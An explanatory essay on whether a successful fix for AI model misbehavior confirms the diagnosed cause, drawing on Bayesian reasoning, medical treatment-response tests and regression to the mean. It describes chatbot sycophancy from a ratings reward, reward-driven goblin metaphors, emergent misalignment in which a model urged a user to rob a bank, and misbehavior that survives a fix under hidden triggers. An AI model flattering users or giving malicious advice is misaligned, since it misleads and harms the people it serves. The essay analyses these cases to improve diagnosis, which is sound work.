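# Whether a successful fix confirms the diagnosed cause of model misbehavior

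## What is being inferred when a fix works?

When an AI model misbehaves, its developers usually form a diagnosis, or a view about what caused the behavior, and then try a fix. The fix may be new instructions to the model, a return to an earlier version, more training, or the removal of some training data. If the behavior stops, developers often conclude that the diagnosis was right, as doctors do when a patient recovers on a drug and programmers do when a patch makes an error message go away. Whether that conclusion follows depends on what else could have made the behavior stop.

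Suppose a company updates its chatbot, and within days users notice that it flatters them. It praises hopeless business plans and agrees with people who are plainly wrong. The engineers suspect a reward, recently added to the training, for answers that earn a thumbs-up from users. They retrain the model without this reward, and the flattery stops. In their report, they write that the reward caused the flattery.

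The report claims that the fix works, meaning that the retrained model no longer flatters, and that the diagnosis is true, meaning that the thumbs-up reward caused the flattery. It also implies that the flattery ended because the reward's influence ended. The engineers have seen evidence only that the fix works, and even that claim needs some care. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that a mitigation can appear to succeed while the misbehavior still occurs in response to triggers that ordinary tests lack.

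Even if the fix works, the diagnosis may be false. The flattery may have come from a batch of gushing example answers, whose effect any further training would have diluted. The diagnosis may also be true but have nothing to do with the success. Suppose the reward did teach the model to flatter, and the engineers dropped it but started the retraining from the flattering model instead of a clean earlier copy, adding a few thousand examples of candid feedback in the same run. Dropping the reward would only have stopped further training toward flattery, while the candid examples removed the flattery the model had already learned.

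A working fix can be enough for a manager who wants the complaints to end, but an engineer deciding whether to train next year's model on thumbs-up ratings needs to know whether the diagnosis is true.

Some researchers separate the claim that a fix works from the claim about what caused the problem. *Vernier* (2026) examines a gap in how well language models answer questions about cause and effect, which appears when placeholders replace the names in a question. A small amount of further training on paired versions of each question could close the gap. The team took this to show that the gap is removable, but treated their explanation for it as a separate claim. They proposed that the model still holds what it needs to answer, in a form that no longer lines up with the question. They also listed results that would count against this explanation, such as a generic training method producing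 the same improvement without the paired versions. Some of the listed results appeared in two model families, Phi-3 and Gemma, and the team narrowed its claims accordingly.

### Where a fix can act

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, and a procedure that uses them to predict how a text continues. Developers first set the parameters in pretraining, where the model learns to predict enormous quantities of text, and then adjust them in post-training to turn the model into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's post-training process. It starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from ideal answers written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters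 to make high-scoring answers more likely. The many reward signals measure qualities including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights affect the resulting model.

Developers can also change what users see without changing the model's parameters. They can edit the system prompt, which is the standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message, or the serving code around the model. Serving code assembles the model's input, controls how randomly it chooses words, and may filter its output.

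The engineers with the flattering chatbot therefore had at least five places to intervene. They could have cleaned the pretraining data and retrained the model from scratch, at great expense. They could have removed gushing answers from the fine-tuning examples, or dropped or reweighted a reward signal. They could have added a line to the system prompt telling the model not to flatter, or changed the serving code so that the model no longer received notes about the user's earlier conversations. Any of these might have worked, and it would be odd if each success confirmed a different cause.

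The closest real example is from April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, then began restoring the previous version the next day. Neither step isolated a cause. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but had caused the problem together. One of them was a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the combined changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. If so, either removing the ratings signal or giving the primary signal more weight might well have fixed the problem.

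### What "the cause" can mean

The engineers' diagnosis is also ambiguous, because "the cause of the flattery" can mean whatever in training first produced the behavior, what keeps it in the model now, or what triggers it in a given conversation, such as a user mentioning that they are proud of a poem.

Philosophers and doctors have drawn similar distinctions. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, separated triggering causes from structuring causes. When a computer user moves the mouse, the movement triggers the cursor's motion, but the hardware and programming are the reason that moving a mouse has this effect. Insomnia research distinguishes what starts a condition from what maintains it. Wright, Tiani and colleagues (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding the Role of Psychological Processes in Disease Development*, build on an older model by the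 sleep researcher Arthur Spielman. A new baby or a lost job may start the insomnia. The person then naps, drinks more coffee and worries about the next day, and these habits can keep the insomnia going after the baby sleeps through the night. Someone who gives up the naps and the coffee may recover, but their recovery would not show that coffee started the insomnia.

The three senses of "cause" referred to different things in a case at OpenAI. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces why the company's models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The clearest trigger was a system prompt that asked for playful language, used when people chose a personality called Nerdy. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The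 likely origin was a reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this signal tended to score answers with creature words above other answers to the same problem. Some of the models' own answers, including ones with goblins, then went back into the fine-tuning data, so each round of training could sustain and strengthen the habit.

OpenAI's fixes acted on each of these. In March 2026 it retired the Nerdy personality, and goblins became rarer in the answers of GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.5, which launched without the Nerdy personality, nevertheless mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, so the earlier drop did not prove that the Nerdy prompt was the cause. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the signal, so OpenAI added an instruction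 against goblins to the prompt in Codex, its coding tool. The company based its diagnosis of the reward signal on the audit, rather than on the success of any fix, and on the observation that as mentions rose in training under the Nerdy prompt, they rose in nearly the same proportion without it. That is good evidence of a link, though the company did not report training a model without the signal for comparison.

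A fix can also act on what sustains a behavior inside the model without changing what originally caused it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in narrow subjects such as car maintenance. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, and told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank. Researchers call this spread of bad behavior from narrow training emergent misalignment. The team compared the model's internal activity before and after the training and found a direction in that activity, which they named the "toxic persona". Pushing the activity away from this direction while the model was answering suppressed the malicious answers, even though it did nothing about the wrong advice that had caused them.

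Origins are hard to find directly because each training example has a faint effect spread over a vast number of parameters. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tries to get around this by working with the model's internal activity instead. Even a correct statement of the origin may leave out the part that matters. The engineers say that the thumbs-up reward caused the flattery, and most readers would take this to mean that users gave higher ratings to flattery. But users may have been rewarding thorough answers, which in the company's data also happened to be the flattering ones. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates a similar effect in a very simple simulated model trained with reinforcement learning. The reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action, yet a trait that earned nothing by itself spread when it was correlated with that quality and declined when the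 correlation was negative. Dropping the thumbs-up reward would end the flattery under either explanation. But if users were rewarding thoroughness, a new reward for thoroughness could bring the flattery back without the engineers expecting it. How such training pressures make traits spread is an open research question. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), researchers from several organizations proposed a way to measure these pressures and called identifying them crucial for interventions that address the root cause.

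### How far a success should move belief

The engineers reason that if the thumbs-up reward caused the flattery, retraining the model without that reward will stop the flattery. The flattery did stop after retraining, so they conclude that the reward caused it. This inference, which logicians call affirming the consequent, is invalid because the flattery could have stopped for some other reason.

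The same pattern appears in research plans. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) discusses three ways that language models go wrong when explaining the actions of other AI agents, including sycophancy. It proposes a fix, not yet tried, that would make the explaining model compare the chosen action with the next-best one. The paper argues that if this reduces all three failures, they share one cause. But an instruction that makes a model more careful in general could reduce all three even if their causes are different.

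A successful fix can still be evidence, and Bayes' theorem gives the amount. Let D be the diagnosis and S the success of the fix. The theorem puts the probability of D, once S is known, at P(D) × P(S given D) / P(S). The same holds for "not D". Dividing one by the other cancels P(S) and leaves the odds form:

odds of D after the success = odds of D before × P(S given D) / P(S given not D)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the success if the diagnosis is right divided by its probability if the diagnosis is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) describes it as a measure of how much better a hypothesis predicts the data than its negation does. Doctors use the same ratio to interpret diagnostic tests.

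Suppose that before the retraining the engineers gave their diagnosis a probability of 30%, or odds of 0.43 (3 to 7). Suppose also that this kind of retraining stops flattery 90% of the time if the diagnosis is right and 60% of the time if it is wrong. When the retraining works, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, which raises the odds to 0.64 and the probability to about 39%, so the diagnosis is still more likely false than true. If the retraining would succeed only 10% of the time with a wrong diagnosis, the ratio would be 9, raising the odds to 3.86 and the probability to about 79%.

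The chance that the retraining would work if the diagnosis were wrong matters far more here than the chance that it would work if the diagnosis were right. If the engineers were certain that it would work given a correct diagnosis, but still gave it a 60% chance of working given a wrong one, its success would raise their confidence in the diagnosis only to about 42%. People seldom think about the chance of success under a wrong diagnosis, because that requires imagining that they are wrong.

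In practice, a fix may have a high chance of working even if the diagnosis is wrong. Wang and colleagues found that a few hundred harmless examples restored good behavior in models trained on wrong advice and insecure code, even when the examples had nothing to do with alignment. A developer with a mistaken theory of the cause could have picked almost any harmless data and seen a cure. It is unclear how general this is. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, switched an open model, Qwen2.5-14B, back and forth between risky and safe financial advice, and at first about 40 safe examples seemed to repair it. Then they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. This result makes it less likely that just any retraining will work. It also shows that much of a fix's apparent success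 can come from something its designers had not considered.

The diagnosis can be wrong in several ways. The engineers' remaining 70% could be split evenly between two other causes of the flattery. One is gushing example answers, which almost any retraining would dilute, so this fix would succeed 90% of the time. The other is the pretraining text, in which case the fix would succeed 30% of the time. The average is still 60%, so after the success the thumbs-up diagnosis is at 39%, as before. But the pretraining explanation has dropped from 35% to 15%, and the example-answer explanation has risen from 35% to 46%, making it the most likely of the three.

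The engineers did learn something from the retraining, mostly about pretraining. But its success could not show whether the thumbs-up reward or the example answers caused the misbehavior, because both explanations predicted it equally well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, evidence comes to support a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. This evidence did not undermine the strongest competitor. Philosophers of science call this contrastive underdetermination, in which the evidence that confirms one theory may confirm a rival just as well.

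### What a failed fix shows

A failed fix doesn't by itself disprove the diagnosis, though the engineers might have dropped theirs at once if the flattery had continued. Failure would disprove the diagnosis if a true diagnosis guaranteed that the fix would work. But even with a true diagnosis, the fix works only if the retraining runs long enough, the reward is really gone, and no other part of the training teaches the same behavior.

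Pierre Duhem made this point about physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives a well-known illustration. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and doubted the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, they proposed another planet, Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and Einstein later explained Mercury's orbit with general relativity.

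How much a failure should count against the diagnosis depends on how strong the fix was. With the same starting belief of 30%, three kinds of retraining give these results:

| Kind of retraining | Succeeds if diagnosis is right | Succeeds if diagnosis is wrong | Belief after success | Belief after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, and cures most flattery whatever its source | 90% | 60% | 39% | 10% |
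| Strong, and cures little except flattery from this reward | 90% | 10% | 79% | 5% |
| Weak, and cures little except flattery from this reward | 40% | 10% | 63% | 22% |

If the weak retraining fails, the engineers have hardly any reason to change their minds about the diagnosis, though its success would be strong support. When a strong retraining cures almost anything, its success only weakly supports the diagnosis, but its failure would be strong evidence against it.

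*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a failed fix that was only weak evidence against the diagnosis. A model tended to write questionable fan fiction, and a training stage that used pairs of preferred and rejected answers was making this worse. The researchers filtered out examples that matched certain text patterns, but the model still picked up the habit to some degree. Such examples could still have been teaching it, because the researchers then found a substantially larger cluster of similar samples in the data from the earlier supervised fine-tuning stage, which the filter had never touched. They suggested that the preference training was amplifying a habit the model already had.

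Someone can defend any diagnosis, however bad, by saying that the fix was too weak, just as they can defend a theory of gravity by proposing another hidden planet. In this case the researchers looked for the missing examples and found them.

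## What has medicine learned from diagnosing by treatment response?

Doctors have long inferred that a patient has a disease because its treatment helped. They call this diagnosis *ex juvantibus*, Latin for "from what helps", or treatment-response diagnosis. A later scan, blood test or bacterial culture often shows whether the patient had the disease, so researchers can measure how well the inference works. They calculate the likelihood ratio, which is the share of patients with the disease who improve on the treatment divided by the share of patients without the disease who improve on it.

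Doctors usually diagnose by treatment response when the signs are unclear. Glasziou, Rose and colleagues (2009), in *Diagnosis using "test of treatment"*, recommend it when one diagnosis is already very probable, the treatment works for most people who have the disease, and the doctor can measure a result within a short time. They warn that it can easily lead to a wrong diagnosis and that nobody has measured the accuracy of most such tests.

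A patient can improve on a drug for a disease they don't have. Many illnesses pass on their own, and people tend to see a doctor when they feel worst, so some improvement would often follow without treatment. Expectation and attention can also make people feel better (the placebo effect). Some drugs relieve many diseases, as steroids do with inflammation of almost any origin. Others act on a later step between the cause and the symptom. Paracetamol, for example, lowers a fever without treating the infection behind it.

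### Nitroglycerin and chest pain

Nitroglycerin widens blood vessels and relieves angina, the pain of a heart muscle short of blood. Emergency doctors often took relief after a dose as a sign that chest pain came from the heart. Henrikson and colleagues tested this belief in a 2003 study, which they also describe in *Can chest pain relief by nitroglycerin predict active CAD*. They followed 459 patients who had received nitroglycerin for chest pain in an ambulance or emergency department and were then admitted to the hospital. The patients rated their pain on a ten-point scale before and after a single dose, and the researchers counted a drop of at least half as relief.

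Blood tests, stress tests and images of the arteries later showed that 141 of the patients had active coronary artery disease and 275 did not. The cause remained unclear in the other 43. Nitroglycerin relieved the pain of 49 of the 141 patients with the disease (35%) and 113 of the 275 without it (41%), for a likelihood ratio of 0.85. A doctor who gave heart disease a 30% chance before the dose should lower that to about 27% after seeing relief. This small drop could be due to chance, so relief probably didn't help the doctor judge whether a patient had heart disease.

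The researchers suggested two explanations. One is that nitroglycerin also relaxes spasms of the esophagus, a common alternative cause of chest pain in the emergency department. The other is that nitroglycerin is usually the first treatment patients receive there, and some may feel better simply because someone is attending to them.

The study covered only the first dose, and the patients' own doctors decided which further heart tests to order. Its result may not apply outside the emergency department. In an editorial summarized by Sadovsky in *Tips from Other Journals*, Gibbons accepted that the finding might hold for acute chest pain but argued that the response is informative in people with chronic stable angina. Later research covered by The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, also found the drug unreliable as a test, but again only in emergency settings. Both views can be right,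 because the likelihood ratio depends on what else could be causing the pain in a doctor's patients.

### Acid suppressants and reflux

In gastroesophageal reflux disease, stomach acid rises into the esophagus and causes heartburn. The usual treatment is proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid production, and many doctors take a quick response to them as confirmation of reflux. Studies of this test usually report its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease who respond, and its specificity, the share of people without it who don't respond. The likelihood ratio of a response is the sensitivity divided by one minus the specificity.

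A 2004 meta-analysis by Numans and colleagues pooled trials that compared patients' response to a proton pump inhibitor (PPI), a drug that reduces stomach acid, with 24-hour monitoring of acid in the esophagus. Glasziou and colleagues quote its figures, a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 54%. This means that 78% of patients whose monitoring showed reflux disease responded to the drug, but so did 46% of those whose monitoring did not. *Diagnostic Accuracy of the Proton Pump Inhibitor Test in Gastroesophageal Reflux Disease* (2023) pooled 19 studies with 1,691 patients who had typical reflux symptoms or chest pain that did not come from the heart. Unbound Medicine's *A PPI test does not improve diagnosis of GERD* summarizes a smaller study in primary care. Skyscape, a medical reference service, reports the results of a 2005 meta-analysis that also looked at patients who took a placebo.

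| Patients | Treatment | Improved, with reflux | Improved, without reflux | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected reflux (Numans and colleagues) | Acid suppressant | 78% | 46% | 1.7 |
| Typical reflux symptoms (2023 meta-analysis) | Acid suppressant | 79% | 55% | 1.4 |
| Reflux-like symptoms in primary care (Unbound Medicine) | Acid suppressant | 91% | 74% | 1.2 |
| Chest pain not from the heart (2023 meta-analysis) | Acid suppressant | 79% | 21% | 3.8 |
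| Chest pain not from the heart (Skyscape) | Acid suppressant | 80% | 26% | 3.1 |
| Chest pain not from the heart (Skyscape) | Placebo | 19% | 23% | 0.8 |

In the primary care study, 70% of the patients had reflux. Among those who responded to the drug, 75% had it, so a response raised the probability of reflux by only five percentage points. The drug helped nine in ten patients with reflux, but it also helped most of those without it.

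In people with chest pain, the same acid-suppressing drugs are a moderately good test for reflux. Among patients with reflux, 80% improved on the drug and 19% on a placebo. Among patients without reflux, about a quarter improved on either one, so their improvement probably had nothing to do with acid. The test may work better for chest pain because other likely causes, such as a strained chest muscle, do not respond to acid suppression.

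These ratios also depend on the test used to decide who has reflux. If 24-hour monitoring misses some cases, some of the people counted as improving without reflux actually had it, and the true likelihood ratio is higher.

### Antibiotics and tuberculosis

Doctors in many poorer countries use treatment response to rule out tuberculosis. Sputum tests miss some cases, so when a patient with a persistent cough tests negative, the doctor prescribes an ordinary antibiotic that has almost no effect on the tuberculosis bacterium. If the patient gets better, the doctor concludes that they had some other chest infection. If not, the doctor looks further for tuberculosis or starts treating it.

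Divala, Fielding and colleagues (2020), in *Utility of broad-spectrum antibiotics for diagnosing pulmonary tuberculosis in adults*, estimated that using antibiotics to help diagnose tuberculosis accounts for at least 26.5 million courses a year. They found only eight studies of its accuracy, with 2,786 participants. In the pooled results, 33% of patients with tuberculosis improved on the antibiotic, compared with 73% of patients without tuberculosis. Improvement therefore had a likelihood ratio of 2.2 for not having the disease. Results varied widely across the eight studies, which could not show how many patients would have improved without the drug.

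In *Trial-of-antibiotics to assist tuberculosis diagnosis in symptomatic adults in Malawi (ACT-TB study)*, Divala, Corbett and colleagues (2023) enrolled 1,583 adults at two health centers in Malawi. All had a cough and had felt unwell for at least two weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to azithromycin, amoxicillin, or usual care with no immediate antibiotic. On day 8 they asked whether the person felt better, the same or worse, and compared the answers with laboratory tests of sputum from the first and eighth days.

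| Group | Improved, without tuberculosis | Improved, with tuberculosis | Likelihood ratio for not having tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No immediate antibiotic | 310 of 392 (79%) | 29 of 39 (74%) | 1.06 |
| Azithromycin | 340 of 383 (89%) | 25 of 28 (89%) | 0.99 |
| Amoxicillin | 346 of 387 (89%) | 23 of 30 (77%) | 1.17 |

Most participants felt better within a week, whatever their illness or treatment. Among those without tuberculosis, antibiotics raised the share who improved by about ten percentage points, so roughly nine in ten of those who improved on an antibiotic would probably have improved without one. About 6% of participants had tuberculosis. If a doctor used that figure as a patient's initial probability of tuberculosis, improvement on amoxicillin would lower the probability by less than one percentage point, and improvement on azithromycin would not lower it.

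The trial had few patients with tuberculosis, so the ratios are imprecise, and the participants knew whether they were taking an antibiotic. But the ratios would have to be far higher for the practice to be a useful test, and the researchers concluded that their results did not support its routine use.

An antibiotic can also help a patient who does have tuberculosis. Divala, Fielding and colleagues (2018) noted in the plan for their review, *Sensitivity and specificity of using trial-of-antibiotics versus sputum mycobacteriology*, that people with tuberculosis can catch a second bacterial infection. The antibiotic may clear this infection and make them feel better. The doctor would then correctly conclude that they had an ordinary chest infection but wrongly rule out tuberculosis.

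### Antidepressants and serotonin

Doctors use all these tests to find out which of several known diseases a patient has. Researchers have also used treatment response to infer what a disease consists of. The best-known example is the theory that depression comes from a lack of serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells.

The serotonin theory of depression grew out of the effects of drugs. *Serotonin's Role in Mental Health Is More Complex than We Thought* (Hlavinka, 2026) recounts that the English psychiatrist Alec Coppen proposed it in 1967, based partly on a study he had run with two colleagues four years earlier. In that study, patients on an early type of antidepressant improved when they also took tryptophan, which the body turns into serotonin. Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), such as Prozac and Zoloft, came later. They block a protein that takes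 serotonin back into nerve cells, and the standard account was that this left more serotonin available to carry signals. Advertisers told the public that depression might come from a chemical imbalance that the drugs corrected.

Lacasse and Leo (2005), in *Serotonin and Depression*, objected that nobody takes aspirin's success against headaches as proof that headaches come from low aspirin in the brain. They also gave reasons to expect SSRIs to help even if depression were not a serotonin deficit:

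- In randomized trials, bupropion and reboxetine worked as well as SSRIs, although neither has much effect on serotonin.
- US regulators had approved SSRIs for eight psychiatric diagnoses, including obsessive-compulsive disorder and premenstrual dysphoric disorder. It would be strange if one deficit caused them all.
- In the trials that drug companies had submitted to regulators, placebos produced about 80% of the improvement that antidepressants did. The authors noted that a real shortage, such as the lack of insulin in diabetes, does not respond to placebos in this way.

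Sarek (2006), in *Evident Exception in Clinical Practice Not Sufficient to Break Traditional Hypothesis*, added the case of tianeptine. Doctors in several European countries had prescribed it for depression for over a decade, although it was thought to increase serotonin reuptake, the opposite of what an SSRI does.

The aspirin comparison shows that the inference is invalid, but the serotonin theory could still be true. Aspirin's success is evidence that prostaglandins, whose production it blocks, play some part in headache pain. Likewise, the success of SSRIs is some evidence that serotonin signaling can affect mood. The claim that depressed people have too little serotonin goes well beyond that and needs its own evidence.

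Moncrieff, Cooper and colleagues (2022) concluded in *The serotonin theory of depression* that there was no convincing evidence that low serotonin causes depression. Their umbrella review covered 17 studies, mostly existing reviews and meta-analyses, across six lines of research. Levels of serotonin's main breakdown product in spinal fluid were no different in depressed people. Lowering serotonin through diet did not depress most healthy volunteers. A genetic study of 115,257 people found no link between depression and a variant of the gene for the protein that SSRIs block. Blood levels of serotonin were lower in people who took antidepressants, whether or not they were depressed, so in some earlier comparisons the treatment may have produced the deficit that researchers took for the cause of depression.

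Many psychiatrists disagreed with the review. Jauhar, Arnone and colleagues (2023), in *A leaky umbrella has little value*, criticized its methods and choice of evidence. They argued that it had played down the finding that lowering serotonin through diet caused a large fall in mood in people who had recovered from depression and were not taking medication. They also pointed to studies in which depressed people had less tryptophan in their blood. These objections rest on direct evidence and support the more modest view that low serotonin matters in people who are already vulnerable. But they ended by arguing that the proven efficacy of SSRIs lends credibility to their position, which is the inference Lacasse and Leo had attacked.

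Möller and Falkai (2023), in *Is the serotonin hypothesis/theory of depression still relevant?*, write that the efficacy of antidepressants can stand independently of the serotonin theory, with the drugs' action on serotonin simply a useful way of relieving depression. In the same paragraph, they suggest that trials of these drugs could provide "ex juvantibus support" for the theory, meaning support from patients' response to treatment. Such trials give the theory only a little support, because the drugs could well help even if it were wrong.

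Critics of Moncrieff and colleagues have a stronger case when they object that the review drew conclusions about treatment without examining whether the drugs work. *The Serotonin Fixation*, an article by psychiatrists in *Psychiatric Times*, likewise argued that how SSRIs work is no guide to whether they are safe and effective.

The disagreement has narrowed since. Philip Cowen, who co-wrote the reply by Jauhar and colleagues, told Hlavinka that serotonin probably plays a role in depression but is not the main factor. Researchers have also begun to measure serotonin release in living brains. In one brain-imaging study, 17 people in a depressive episode, some of whom also had Parkinson's disease, released less serotonin than healthy volunteers after taking a drug that normally increases its release. Such measurements are better evidence for or against a deficit than any number of successful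 prescriptions, but this study is too small to settle the question.

### When a response is strong evidence

In some diseases, the response to treatment is strong evidence for the diagnosis. The standard example is Parkinson's disease, whose slowness and stiffness come from a shortage of the chemical messenger dopamine in part of the brain. The brain converts the drug levodopa into dopamine. The UK Parkinson's Disease Society Brain Bank criteria, long a standard for diagnosis, list among the supporting signs an excellent response to levodopa (an improvement of 70 to 100%) and a response that lasts at least five years. The criteria that the International Parkinson and Movement Disorder Society published in 2015 also count a dramatic response in favor of the diagnosis. Under these criteria, a complete lack of response to a high dose rules out Parkinson's disease in a patient with at least moderate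 symptoms.

Levodopa is a good test for Parkinson's disease because it makes up for a specific chemical shortage. The diseases that doctors most often confuse with Parkinson's, such as multiple system atrophy, usually respond poorly or only for a while. The size and length of the response matter too, because a placebo might produce a modest improvement for a few weeks but is very unlikely to restore near-normal movement for years. As an illustration, if 80% of patients with Parkinson's and 5% of those with similar diseases responded this well, the likelihood ratio would be 16, which would raise a 50% probability of Parkinson's to 94%.

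A large treatment effect is not enough to confirm a diagnosis if rival conditions respond just as strongly. Henrikson and colleagues tried other definitions of pain relief, including stricter ones, and the likelihood ratio stayed close to 1 for each, so even complete relief with nitroglycerin did little to show what caused a patient's chest pain.

An early example of diagnosing by treatment response is the test for myasthenia gravis, a disease that makes muscles tire quickly. Glasziou and colleagues date the test to 1937, when doctors began using the drug physostigmine. Doctors later switched to edrophonium, which wears off too fast to be a lasting treatment but is useful in a test for the same reason. If a patient's drooping eyelids lift within a minute or so of an injection and sag again a few minutes later, the improvement is unlikely to be a coincidence. For polymyalgia rheumatica, which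 causes pain and stiffness in the shoulders and hips, some doctors give a week of vitamin C tablets, a week of similar-looking steroid tablets, and then another week of vitamin C, to compare the patient's symptoms with and without the steroid.

Even a strong response to treatment supports only part of a causal explanation. Improvement on levodopa can confirm that a patient's symptoms come from a lack of dopamine, but it cannot show why the cells that make dopamine died, and the drug does not stop more of them from dying. The evidence for a dopamine shortage also did not depend on the drug's success. Researchers had found the shortage in the brains of people who had died with Parkinson's disease before anyone tried levodopa as a treatment. In depression, drugs that act on serotonin came first, and researchers have been looking for a serotonin deficit since then.

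The engineers with the flattering chatbot don't know how often their retraining works when theDIAGNOSED cause is wrong, and doctors needed the equivalent figure to judge these medical tests. The engineers could estimate it by training several small models to flatter, some with a thumbs-up reward and others with gushing example answers, and then giving them all the same retraining. If nearly every model stopped flattering, the retraining would be like nitroglycerin in the emergency department, and its success with the original chatbot would be poor evidence that the reward caused the flattery.

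## Did the failure rate fall because of the fix?

So far the engineers have assumed that the retraining stopped the flattery. With a chatbot that millions of people use, they would see only that users reported less flattery after the retraining than before. Reports can drop for reasons unrelated to a fix. If these reports would have dropped anyway, the retraining wasn't a successful fix, and the engineers have learned nothing about the thumbs-up reward.

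### Acting at the worst moment

Developers tend to act on a problem when it looks worst. An extremely high failure count is usually partly bad luck, so the next count will probably be lower even if the fix did nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Suppose a company monitors 200 kinds of misbehavior, and each produces ten reports a week on average. The counts vary only by chance, following the Poisson distribution, a standard model for independent rare events. In a typical week, the worst category will have about 20 reports. If an engineer then adds a line to the system prompt, that category will average ten reports again the next week, so the line will seem to have halved the problem. Even without the new line, a category with 20 reports will have fewer the next week more than 99% of the time.

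In practice, some kinds of misbehavior really are more common than others, so only part of the excess goes away. If m is the average count across categories and V is the variance of their true weekly rates, a good estimate of the true rate of a category with x reports is

m + (x − m) × V / (V + m)

Suppose m and V are both 10, and flattery produced 24 reports last week. Half of the excess over 10 is probably chance, so the estimated underlying rate is 17 reports a week. If the engineers compare the next count with 24 instead of 17, a useless fix will seem to cut flattery by about 29%.

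Regression to the mean can make an ineffective program look very effective. *Health Care Hotspotting* studied a program for patients who used hospitals very heavily. A comparison of the six months before and after enrollment suggested that the program had cut admissions by 38 percentage points. But the trial had assigned patients to the program at random, and admissions fell by a similar amount in the control group. Within 180 days, 62.3% of the patients in the program and 61.7% of the control group were back in the hospital. The economist Amy Finkelstein, who worked on the trial, told MIT News that health care interventions almost by definition come at a time of unusually poor health or high cost.

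Regression to the mean is harder to allow for than to notice. British authorities placed speed cameras partly at sites with many recent collisions. Allsop reviewed the results for the RAC Foundation in *The effectiveness of speed cameras* (2010). In a sample of urban sites with mobile cameras, the estimated fall in fatal and serious collisions was 51.6% after allowing for the general trend, and 17.6% after also allowing for regression to the mean. Allsop thought that this second allowance was probably too large, because it was based on the normal collision rate for all similar roads in six counties, while engineers and police had picked the camera sites for their history of speed-related collisions. He quoted an analyst's complaint: "Give me an appropriate mean, and I will gladly allow for regression to it!" The engineers studying flattery in a three-week-old model would have the same trouble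 estimating its normal rate.

### Changes in the users and in the counting

Press attention can raise the failure rate temporarily. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) describes how reports of chatbots feeding users' delusions went from few to many in the summer of 2025. Such stories can attract people who want to see the behavior. Suppose a chatbot has a million ordinary conversations a week and flatters users excessively in 100 of them. A newspaper story brings 20,000 more conversations from people trying to provoke the flattery, and 1% of these succeed, adding 200 failures. Two weeks later these people have stopped, and the weekly count has fallen from 300 to 100 even though the model hasn't changed.

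The failure rate can also fall because the mix of ordinary uses changes. Suppose the chatbot flatters 50 times per 100,000 conversations about personal matters and 5 times per 100,000 about work. If 70% of conversations are personal, the overall rate is 36.5. If the company then launches a popular coding tool and the personal share drops to 40%, the rate falls to 23, a drop of 37%. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) separates changes in a model's users from faults in its input data. Either can cause the same observed shift, but a change in users may call for retraining, while a data fault may call for repairing the data pipeline.

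Seasonal changes in use can also make a fix look effective. If students' essays account for 40% of the cases in which a chatbot invents a source, a useless fix released in mid-June may seem to remove 40% of those cases by July, when school is out, and then to stop working in September, when classes resume.

A fix is seldom the only change. A company whose customer service bot runs on another firm's model may edit the bot's instructions on Monday, and the firm may update the model without notice on Wednesday. Such updates are common. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) checked 53 endpoints, the addresses where software sends requests to a model, every day for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight.

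The measured failure rate can also fall because the way failures are counted has changed. Suppose a chatbot flatters users excessively in one conversation in 10,000, and an automatic classifier catches 90% of these cases but wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. In a million conversations, it raises about 1,090 flags, of which 90 are correct. If the company improves the classifier and halves the false alarms, the number of flags drops to about 590, a fall of 46%, although the chatbot flatters users as often as before. Similarly, user complaints could fall if the company moved the "report" button into a submenu.

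*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior across OpenAI's releases of the GPT-5 series. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one release than it changed from one release to the next, so only the largest changes between releases stood out. The weekly variation included some real changes, since OpenAI also edited the system prompt between releases. Users' complaints also fluctuate, and Anthropic at first found it hard to distinguish reports of trouble with its coding tool, Claude Code, from normal variation.

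### The arithmetic of rare failures

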